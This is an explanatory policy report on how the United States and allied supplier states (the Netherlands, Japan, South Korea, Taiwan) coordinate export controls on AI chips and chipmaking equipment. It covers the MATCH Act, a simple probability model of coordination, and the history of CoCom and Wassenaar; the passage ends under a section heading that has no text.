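# Coordinating AI chip export controls among the states that supply the hardware

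## Export controls and the states behind an AI chip

An export control is a legal requirement that a firm get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Most of the controls that matter for artificial intelligence apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. Since 2018 the United States has increasingly used such controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. No country makes an AI chip alone. The machines that print the finest circuits come from the Netherlands, much of the memory comes from South Korea, and the processor itself is usually made in Taiwan. Each of these countries has its own export law, licensing office and trade interests with China. If the United States forbids a sale that the others allow, a Chinese buyer can often order from one of them instead.

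### How a control works

Washington asks other governments to match the American system of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. An exporter starts with the control list, which covers goods, software and technology that need a licence. Every entry has a five-character number, and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 3B001, an entry for chipmaking machines, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production equipment. The remaining digits show the reason for the control, and a 99 straight after the letter, as in 3B993, marks a control that the United States imposes alone rather than one that many states share.

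The exporter then looks up the reason for control in a country chart, a table with destinations down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence. The regulation gives a hypothetical example of a $10,000 item, controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, that is being shipped to Chad. Chad has an X under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit is $5,000, but the exporter may qualify for another exception. Otherwise, it must apply for a licence.

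The buyer's identity can trigger the same requirement. The United States keeps an end-user list, the Entity List, which covers people, organisations and even addresses alone. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation that governs it, a party can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe that it is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides what to add. The list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to roughly 3,300 by March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

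Export controls that list companies by name can miss a business once a listed company sells it. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese technology company that BIS had listed the year before, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed technology licensing and partnerships with US and foreign companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A countrywide control, which requires a licence for every buyer in a country, avoids this gap but covers many more sales.

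Whether an exporter gets a licence depends on the licensing policy, the standard that officials apply to applications. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, applications involving firms on the Entity List usually face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Elsewhere they may weigh each case on its merits. A change of policy can undo most of a control without changing which exports need a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of the H200, a powerful AI chip from the US company Nvidia, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence but now had a fair chance of getting one. The law firm Covington points out in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that the relaxation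 covers only exports from the United States, so the same chip shipped to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

Other governments' export control systems have much the same parts. The European Union has common rules on dual-use goods, but the member states carry them out, so the Dutch government decides on exports of Dutch machines. China passed a comprehensive export control law in 2020 and in 2025 placed licence requirements on several rare earths, including some that chipmakers need. US controls reach further, because under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims authority over goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

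### Following one chip

The H200 shows how many governments are involved in a single product. Nvidia's engineers design it with electronic design automation software, which lays out and checks billions of transistors before the chip is made. Rival software is hard to write because it must model a particular factory's process, and the existing software firms develop those models with the factories over years. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers of this software that they needed a licence for sales to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, it dropped the requirement that July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms.

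The design goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which builds up circuits on a silicon wafer by printing patterns with light, laying down thin films and etching parts of them away. TSMC needs EUV lithography machines for the finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes them, and it relies on precision optics from Zeiss in Germany, as the Washington think tank CNAS explains in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026). Older immersion DUV machines can also make AI chips, but with more steps. Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, calls advanced lithography the most acute chokepoint in China's supply chain. A factory also needs deposition, etching and inspection tools, mostly from American and Japanese firms, and engineers to keep all the equipment running.

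Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data. Manufacturers make each stack by thinning memory chips, piling them up and connecting them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. A fault in one layer can ruin the stack. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging then joins memory and processor on a base whose wiring is far finer than a circuit board's. TSMC also does this for Nvidia, and a mistake here wastes expensive parts that other plants have already finished. In its *Secure Line Readout* (2026), FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, describes memory and packaging as hard physical problems on which China is making progress and the United States has limited direct leverage.

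Unlike the other steps in the supply chain, shipping is easy to replace. If one freight forwarder asks too many questions, a smuggler can find another, and the goods can pass through any country whose customs officers are not looking for them. Passing a lawful export on to a forbidden buyer or country is called diversion. Suri describes smugglers moving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia server racks through Southeast Asia, and in one recent case using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number labels and stick them back on. For legal sales, the January 2026 rule requires independent laboratory tests in the United States, so an H200 that TSMC made in Taiwan has to cross the Pacific before Nvidia can sell it to a customer in China.

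### What has to match

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking tools. It needs alignment from them, meaning that supplier states' controls have the same practical effect on the same items, buyers, services and dates. A supplier state is any state with legal authority over a firm that supplies one layer of the hardware. "Same practical effect" comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill that would press allies to adopt controls equivalent to America's on chipmaking equipment. The phrase leaves each foreign government free to choose the legal form of its controls. The bill is also a useful guide to what alignment involves, because it spells out each of the five parts.

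Two governments can both list immersion DUV machines and still control different ones, because an entry may depend on a performance figure such as overlay, which measures how accurately a machine aligns each printed layer with the one before. The bill would remove that figure and cover every immersion DUV machine. It would also presumptively cover everything under 3B993, which the American numbering system marks as a control the United States imposes alone, so allies would be matching an American entry rather than one they had agreed on together.

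The controls must also reach the same buyers and destinations. If one state restricts a whole country and another restricts only a few named factories, every unnamed factory can buy from the second state. The United States has left gaps too. As of September 2025 it had not listed CXMT, a firm that leads China's effort to develop HBM, and the Congressional Research Service observed that CXMT could still buy American chipmaking equipment. Ownership also affects which buyers the controls reach. The MATCH Act would spare existing factories in China that belong to companies headquartered outside the countries of concern. Park notes that US guidance of May 2026 addresses advanced computing exports to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China.

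Licensing policy is the third element. Two states with the same lists and the same buyers will let different shipments through if one presumes denial and the other decides case by case. The bill therefore asks allies for both a licence requirement and a "policy of denial".

Servicing and parts are the fourth. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely. CNAS reports that ASML and other firms have continued to service equipment already in China, and that experts expect China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without that help. A ban on new sales that still allows servicing therefore lets the buyer keep using much of the equipment it already has.

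The last element is timing. The United States issued its main rules in October 2022, but Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, which gave Chinese factories most of a year to buy equipment. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting the bill, argues that such lags have let China stockpile equipment even when allies eventually adopted similar controls. The bill would give allies 150 days from enactment to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days.

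The coordination burden is the work of making these five things match and keeping them matched. BIS tightened its China rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, then both tightened and loosened them in 2025. Each change by one government leaves the others out of step until they act under their own laws, and someone usually profits from the mismatch. The main complaint in the sponsors' statement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), is backfilling, where a firm in one state takes the sales that another state's firm has been forbidden to make. On the allies' side, CNAS says no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. CNAS supports the bill but concedes that Washington is asking allied firms to give up Chinese revenue while American companies may still sell some advanced AI chips there.

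### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified its October 2022 rules on the grounds that advanced chips and supercomputers can be used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, the stated aim was to make it harder for China to buy or produce some advanced chips with military uses. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider purpose that includes sustaining the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. This difference probably matters for coordination, because the Dutch or Japanese government can share the military concern without wanting to lose sales for the wider purpose.

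Analysts disagree about whether the controls serve either aim. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and high-end chips, and have clearly sped up Beijing's drive for self-reliance. CNAS replies that the drive long predates the controls, that China still cannot make advanced chips at scale, and that Chinese engineers learn a good deal from the foreign tools and service visits that current rules permit. A separate dispute concerns sales of the chips themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the H200 decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security release, arguing that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Critics answer that such sales fill gaps China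 cannot yet fill for itself.

### From CoCom to the MATCH Act

Governments have had to coordinate export controls before. After the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods, and in some sectors the only one, so it could control them alone. That changed as other economies rebuilt. According to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), Congress came to care about allied controls because foreign suppliers could undercut a US ban and would take business from US exporters.

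The first forum, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), dates from 1949. It brought together most NATO members, Japan and Australia to limit exports to the Soviet bloc, China and other communist states. It was informal and largely hidden from the public, partly to shield its members from criticism at home. Its members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It is public, has a much wider membership that includes Russia, and maintains control lists that members agree by consensus and apply voluntarily.

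On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, and both introduced their own rules on chipmaking tools. On 2 April 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to extend US controls to allied equipment if the allies had not matched them in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that his priority was to get the bill removed from the annual US defence legislation, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

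## Working out whose agreement each layer needs

To close a layer, governments have to find every place where a Chinese buyer could still order. A list of firms is only a start, because a government may have authority over several suppliers and share authority over some of them with other governments. ASML ships its machines under Dutch licences, but it buys optics in Germany and gets light sources from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary. SK Hynix and Samsung answer to Seoul, but they also run memory plants in China, as Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, and those plants operate under Chinese law.

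### The firms and their governments

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration across the steps of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The market for access to AI models scores about 1,150, while several of the hardware steps behind it score three to five times the American threshold.

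Design software has the lowest score of the chipmaking steps, at 2,030. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold 74 per cent of the market. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is an American business with a German parent, so Washington can apply its export controls to all three directly. Chinese vendors such as Empyrean sell software for some design tasks, but they offer much less for the most advanced processes.

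Lithography controls need the agreement of more governments. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV machines, and *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper that argues for tighter controls, puts ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90 per cent. The other established maker of immersion machines is Nikon of Japan. EU law lets most dual-use goods move between member states without a licence, so Germany has little say over the Zeiss optics that go to ASML, but it would have a say over replacement optics shipped directly to China. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, has been testing whether a domestic immersion machine designed for older 28-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones.

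According to Akimitsu's figures, five firms sell 70 per cent of all chipmaking equipment. The usual top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Smaller specialists sell the rest, and if a factory cannot do without one of their tools, the government of the firm that makes it must also agree to the controls. China has more substitutes for other chipmaking tools than for lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision as suppliers or developers of tools for assembling HBM, though the publication could not establish what U-Precision sells.

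Three firms under two governments supply the whole HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, with rounding. The concentration index is about 3,900 by firm and about 7,200 by government, with South Korea at 83 per cent. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. A negotiator would need Seoul's agreement in either case, since both firms need its licences.

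Chinese companies are close to producing HBM in volume. Downing found none doing so in November 2026, although Huawei ships HBM of its own without naming the source. CXMT had planned to launch HBM3, an earlier generation, in the first half of the year but had not placed orders for mass production, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In late October, Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company would start making the newer HBM3E within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

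Advanced packaging depends on Taiwan because TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of it. Taiwan also makes 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, though Akimitsu takes that figure from research published in 2021. JCET, a Chinese packaging firm, showed a design for packaging HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, but Wccftech reports that the firm cannot manufacture the design itself.

No state dominates logistics, and many governments have some authority over it. Malaysia alone took 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, by Bernstein's count, so Malaysian customs officers can inspect that memory after it leaves South Korea. No group of states small enough to negotiate with could close this layer, but its governments matter for catching diversion.

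| Layer | Main firms | Governments whose agreement matters | Latest share | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Germany through Siemens | Top three 74% | Covers parts of the job |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with Zeiss optics | Netherlands; Germany for spare optics | ASML 100% | None at production scale |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan; Germany for spare optics; United States through light sources | ASML 90% | A domestic machine on test at SMIC |
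| Other fabrication tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan, and the homes of smaller specialists | Top five 70%, including ASML | Stronger than in lithography |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% | CXMT, with 20–30% of chips working |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% | JCET has a design but cannot manufacture it |
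| Logistics | Many freight forwarders | Every transit state | No dominant firm | Buyers can switch forwarders easily |

### Complements and substitutes

An AI chip needs every physical layer. A factory with lithography machines but no etching tools can't produce chips, and an AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. Economists call such inputs complements. Output cannot exceed what the scarcest layer allows, so governments that fully close one layer can stop production even if the others stay open. Suppliers within a layer are substitutes, so if one refuses to sell, another can backfill. To close a layer, the governments of all its suppliers must therefore make them refuse.

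A refusal also has to withhold the input entirely, because raising its price achieves little. Akimitsu uses the standard result that a 1 per cent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 per cent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a material accounts for one hundredth of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip about 1 per cent more expensive. Without the material, the factory cannot make the chip at any price. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal of which China produces about 99 per cent, so China also controls a layer that it can close. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

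Controls on one layer can also limit production in another. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) describes the company's plans alongside restrictions on the critical equipment it imports. A gap in the tool controls can therefore lead to a gap in the memory controls a year or two later.

Which states have to agree depends on where the line between layers is drawn. Akimitsu counts EUV lithography as a step with few or no ready substitutes, which is right for a firm that has to make a profit. But SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without an EUV machine. It used multi-patterning, exposing the same part of the design two, three or four times on an immersion DUV machine. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with as few as 20 per cent of chips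 working. A buyer willing to absorb that cost can make the same circuit with either machine, so EUV and immersion DUV belong in one layer. To close that layer, the Netherlands has to refuse to sell both machines, and Japan has to refuse to sell the immersion ones.

### An illustrative calculation

We can combine these two relationships using probability. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that state j, one of the suppliers of layer i, refuses to sell. If the states decide independently, layer i closes with probability ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ, the product of its suppliers' chances of refusing. The chance that every layer stays open is then ∏ᵢ(1 − ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ), so the chance that at least one closes is 1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ).

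Suppose, for illustration, that three layers have one, two and three supplier states respectively, and that each state has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its export controls in place.

- The one-state layer closes with probability 0.8.
- The two-state layer closes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- The three-state layer closes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- At least one layer closes with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.36 × 0.488), or about 96.5 per cent.

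The three-state layer has only a roughly even chance of holding, even though each of its members is fairly reliable. But the buyer needs a defector in every layer, and the chance that all of them stay open is only 3.5 per cent.

The formula also suggests that diplomacy reduces the risk most when it targets a layer with a single supplier. Raising that supplier's reliability from 80 to 90 per cent halves the chance of failure, from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent. The same improvement in one member of the three-state layer lowers it only to 3.1 per cent. In practice, packaging is closest to the one-state case and HBM to the two-state case, while fabrication tools need at least three governments.

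### What breaks the formula

The reassuring 96.5 per cent figure assumes that governments decide independently, and they do not. The Dutch trade minister has been working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the MATCH Act, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters and Bloomberg. If the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. One American bill has moved several supplier states in the same direction. CNAS adds that sweeping tariffs and sudden reversals in US trade policy have strained allies generally, and that allies hear conflicting messages from the White House and Congress.

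Suppose the states in the example can face a shared shock. Relations with Washington are calm 80 per cent of the time, and each state then holds firm with probability 0.9. The other 20 per cent of the time, a quarrel with Washington cuts every state's probability to 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all three layers stay open rises from 3.5 to 9.8 per cent because the states now tend to defect at the same time.

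The problem is worse when the same state supplies several layers, as the United States does with design software, fabrication tools and HBM. If one government is the only supplier of the first layer and also supplies the other two, its decision to sell opens all three at once. The chance that at least one layer closes falls back to 80 per cent, that government's own reliability, however firm the others are. The 2025 bargain over design software and rare earths showed that this risk is real.

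Partial leaks cause a different error, because the formula treats every layer as either open or closed. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024. ASML shipped 129 of these machines that year, so the American Enterprise Institute infers that about 90 went to China and estimates that they could sustain several million wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips a year. That estimate is high because it assumes up to 2.4 million exposures a year per machine, which would mean processing 275 wafers an hour without stopping. Even a small fraction of that output, though, would exceed what Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI processors it reportedly shipped in 2025.

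Leaks can also be small. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. If a machine is operating there, the formula would count EUV as open, even though one machine without ASML's engineers and spare parts would probably add little to Chinese output. So a negotiator should also ask how much gets through a leak and whether that amount is growing.

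Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. A buyer with two years' supply will hardly notice a one-year ban. Most of Huawei's 2025 shipments used stockpiled chips that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. The American Enterprise Institute expected that stockpile to run out as new Chinese factories came online in 2026. Late controls give buyers time to build such reserves. The Netherlands, for example, waited until September 2024, a year after its first rules took effect, to extend them to further immersion DUV and inspection tools. A stock of HBM shrinks with each AI processor made, whereas stockpiled machines keep producing for years. A ban on servicing would still wear those machines down, because immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

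The last complication is a domestic substitute, which acts as a supplier that never refuses to sell. Its p is zero, so the product for its layer is zero and the layer cannot close, whatever foreign governments do. In the example, a Chinese supplier in the one-state layer cuts the chance of closing at least one layer from 96.5 to 82.4 per cent. A second Chinese supplier, in the two-state layer, cuts it to 51.2 per cent.

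CSIS's objection that controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance applies here too. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, raised it against the MATCH Act in October 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Dassen has a commercial reason to say so, since ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales, but the claim has some independent support. Economists who used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by doing more research and development at home. However, CXMT's yields show how long it can take for research spending to produce a working machine.

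### How leverage falls as outside supply grows

A substitute usually arrives gradually, so governments need to know how much leverage they lose at each stage. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), by the economists behind the earnings-call study, models this most directly. It considers a powerful state, or hegemon, that threatens to cut off inputs unless a target meets its demands. It measures the hegemon's power as the logarithm of the target's profits with all its inputs, minus the logarithm of its profits after the cut-off, once the target has rearranged its purchases as well as it can. The better the target's position after the cut-off, known as its outside option, the less it will give up to avoid the threat.

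A cut-off multiplies the effective price of foreign supply by (1/(1 − ω)) raised to the power 1/(σ − 1), where ω is the share of that supply the hegemon controls and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. With σ at 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods, losing 80 per cent of supply raises the price by 38 per cent, losing 90 per cent raises it by 58 per cent, and losing 99 per cent raises it by about 150 per cent. With σ at 1.78, their value for financial services, the same losses raise the price to about 8, 19 and 370 times its old level. As ω approaches 1, the price rises without limit because no other foreign suppliers remain.

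This explains why the last supplier to join a control matters so much. If South Korea alone refused to sell HBM, a buyer would lose about 83 per cent of foreign supply, and at the goods value of σ the effective price would rise by roughly 40 per cent. If the United States refused as well, the buyer could get none from abroad at any price. The 40 per cent is only an illustration, because the true σ for HBM is unknown and the shares describe the world market rather than Chinese purchases, but the buyer would lose all foreign supply when the last supplier joined, whatever the value of σ. Clayton and colleagues make the same comparison for whole economies and find that an American coalition including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan has much more power than the United States alone, and that the gain is disproportionately large where the coalition controls almost all supply.

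The formula also implies that even a small rival can greatly weaken a hegemon's power. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that an alternative provider with a 10 per cent market share lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's coercion. Most of the hegemon's loss of power comes while the rival grows from 1 to 10 per cent, and further growth has progressively less effect. The paper gives the example of Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014, partly blunting the financial sanctions of 2022.

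China's CXMT already has about a tenth of the market for ordinary memory. Counterpoint puts its share of revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, at 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 10 per cent a year later. The share slipped to 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data. Counterpoint expects more pressure as rivals ship more expensive HBM4. But prices drove most of the market's growth that quarter, so a falling share of revenue need not mean that CXMT is selling fewer chips. Its share of HBM is still close to zero. If the model is right, the supplier states will lose more leverage while CXMT goes from nothing to a tenth of the HBM available to Chinese buyers than during any later growth.

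The model fits China imperfectly. It treats each target as a small economy that cannot affect world prices, and Clayton and colleagues note that a hegemon has less power over large countries with extensive domestic production. Their estimates use 2019 data for broad sectors, which can hide dependence on a single machine. Clayton and colleagues also study threats, which work best when the hegemon never has to carry them out, whereas states that control chip tools intend to withhold the tools. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines where in the trade network such power originates, which the model leaves aside. It allows for substitution among the suppliers of each input and finds that trade balances between pairs of countries explain almost none of the variation in power. A government's trade surplus or deficit with China is therefore a poor guide to whether the controls need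 its agreement.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2023) traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships. For chips, this favours controlling several layers together, so that a leak in one leaves the others in place. But allies depend on American inputs too, and they can build alternatives if Washington uses that dependence too freely. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own coercion, for instance by submitting to the rules of an international organisation, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network.

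## What the Wassenaar Arrangement can and cannot settle

If Washington wanted to bind itself to shared rules, as Clayton and colleagues suggest, the Wassenaar Arrangement would be the obvious place to start, because its members already keep a common control list for dual-use goods. The United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea all belong to it, and Taiwan is the only main supplier state outside. But the list settles only which items to control, one of the five things that have to match. Each member still decides which buyers to restrict, how to judge applications, how to treat servicing and, in practice, when to start. Wassenaar's predecessor had more say over licences.

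### CoCom and its vetoes

British and French officials led the talks that produced CoCom, after learning how far the Soviet Union had got with an atomic weapon. American officials encouraged this because they thought it made an agreement more likely. By January 1950 nine governments had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and membership later grew to 17. About 30 staff ran the secretariat from an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

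CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members agreed its lists by consensus and applied them under their own laws, much as Wassenaar's members do now, but they had less freedom over individual sales. A government needed every other member's agreement to a "general exception" before it could let a firm send a highly controlled item to a proscribed country. Denmark could in principle block a British sale to Poland. CoCom also had a no-undercut rule, so once one member had refused a licence for a product and a destination, no other member could grant one. Casey points out that the United States both requested and vetoed the most exceptions, and that its partners noticed. Members accepted these limits partly because they learned what the others were selling, so a government could ask its own firms to give up an order with less fear that a neighbour would quietly take it.

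CoCom's members never agreed on what the controls were for. American policymakers often wanted something close to a total embargo to hold back the whole Soviet economy, which would cost the United States little because it depended little on trade with the East. Its annual exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. European governments had more trade to lose. The Korean War persuaded them to accept tighter controls for a few years, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing CoCom to drop goods from its lists, and for most of the next four decades it controlled only items with clear military uses.

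American officials who wanted stricter controls than CoCom's acted outside the committee. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for a modern version of CoCom. From 1984 the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada, restricted supercomputer exports more tightly than CoCom required.

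CoCom members' vetoes did not help when an exporter lied to its own government. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, shipped the Soviet Union milling machines that could cut along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. A Soviet shipyard used the machines to shape submarine propellers, and a more precisely shaped propeller is quieter and harder to track. CoCom's list covered such machines, but Toshiba Machine had described them to the Japanese trade ministry as a simpler model. The ministry licensed the sale and had no reason to ask other members for an exception, so none of them could veto it.

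An employee of the trading company involved reported the deal to CoCom in late 1985. CoCom had no investigators of its own, and the Japanese ministry that investigated accepted the company's denial. The story became public only in 1987, after American officials had pressed Tokyo. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two employees suspended sentences, and Japan tightened its export law. The US Congress imposed a heavier penalty in 1988, shutting Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still in dispute, since its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The case, which involved a false licence application, showed that CoCom's controls were only as good as the weakest national licensing office.

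### What Wassenaar kept and dropped

By the early 1990s, many US allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia and the other former Soviet states into the world economy. The negotiators who replaced it with Wassenaar kept its informality, its consensus on lists and its reliance on national law, but dropped the parts that constrained individual sales.

A Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to export a listed item. If another member has refused the same sale, the first has to consult or notify that government, but may then go ahead. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, stress that everything the members agree to binds them politically, not legally, and Wassenaar has no way to enforce it. In 2001, the US Senate's banking committee, which wanted the no-undercut rule back, called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the export control regimes.

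Members also agreed in the founding documents that Wassenaar would not be directed against any state or group of states and would not impede "bona fide civil transactions". A government can list EUV machines there because they are sensitive, and must then require a licence to export them, but it cannot cite Wassenaar as an agreement to deny them to a commercial Chinese factory.

Servicing falls largely outside the rules too. The list covers the know-how needed to develop or produce many controlled items, but a general note exempts the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment whose export a government has authorised. After a legal export, the machine's maker can therefore send repair instructions without breaching the arrangement.

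All members must agree before a new one can join Wassenaar, which has grown to 42 states, the latest being India in 2017. China applied in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its record on weapons proliferation and the application stalled. Since Wassenaar is not aimed at China, members can control sales there without China belonging. If China joined, it would be another government able to block new chip entries. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute on arms and security, nevertheless suggested in June 2026 that members look again at China's application, because membership might draw Beijing away from export controls of its own that go well beyond the shared lists. China says the regimes unduly restrict peaceful trade, and several developing countries have repeated this complaint at the United Nations.

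Taiwan's absence matters more for AI hardware. Taiwan has adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's, so a new entry may eventually apply to TSMC, but its government can't propose entries or vote on them. Malaysia and Singapore, where customs checks could help catch diversion, aren't members either.

### From a proposal to a national rule

An entry on the control list starts with a member's proposal. Wassenaar's Experts Group, which the Netherlands currently chairs, works out the technical definition and performance threshold, while the General Working Group handles policy. The plenary, a meeting of all members usually held in Vienna in December, then decides whether to adopt the entry, and any member can block it. Getting a technology onto the list can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

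Members then have to change their own laws, which took the EU almost a year in its latest update. According to documents in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), Wassenaar's members met on 3 and 4 December 2025, and officials from the EU governments discussed a draft of the new EU list on 27 January 2026 and a revised one on 21 April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September, the Council and the European Parliament had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 20 November. The two previous updates took about as long, going by the dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

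| Wassenaar plenary | Commission acts | EU publishes the law | Time since plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | About 11 months |
| 3 December 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | About 11 months |
| 3–4 December 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | About 11½ months |

The United States has adopted Wassenaar changes a little faster than the EU. BIS added the main chip items from the 2019 plenary to its rules in October 2020 and those from 2021 in August 2022. A proposal that needed the full three years in Vienna would become EU law almost four years after a government made it. By comparison, BIS rewrote its China rules four times between 2022 and 2025.

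The Wassenaar Arrangement sets a minimum, so any member can control more without waiting for the others to agree. However, firms in a state that does wait can keep selling.

### What it delivered for chips

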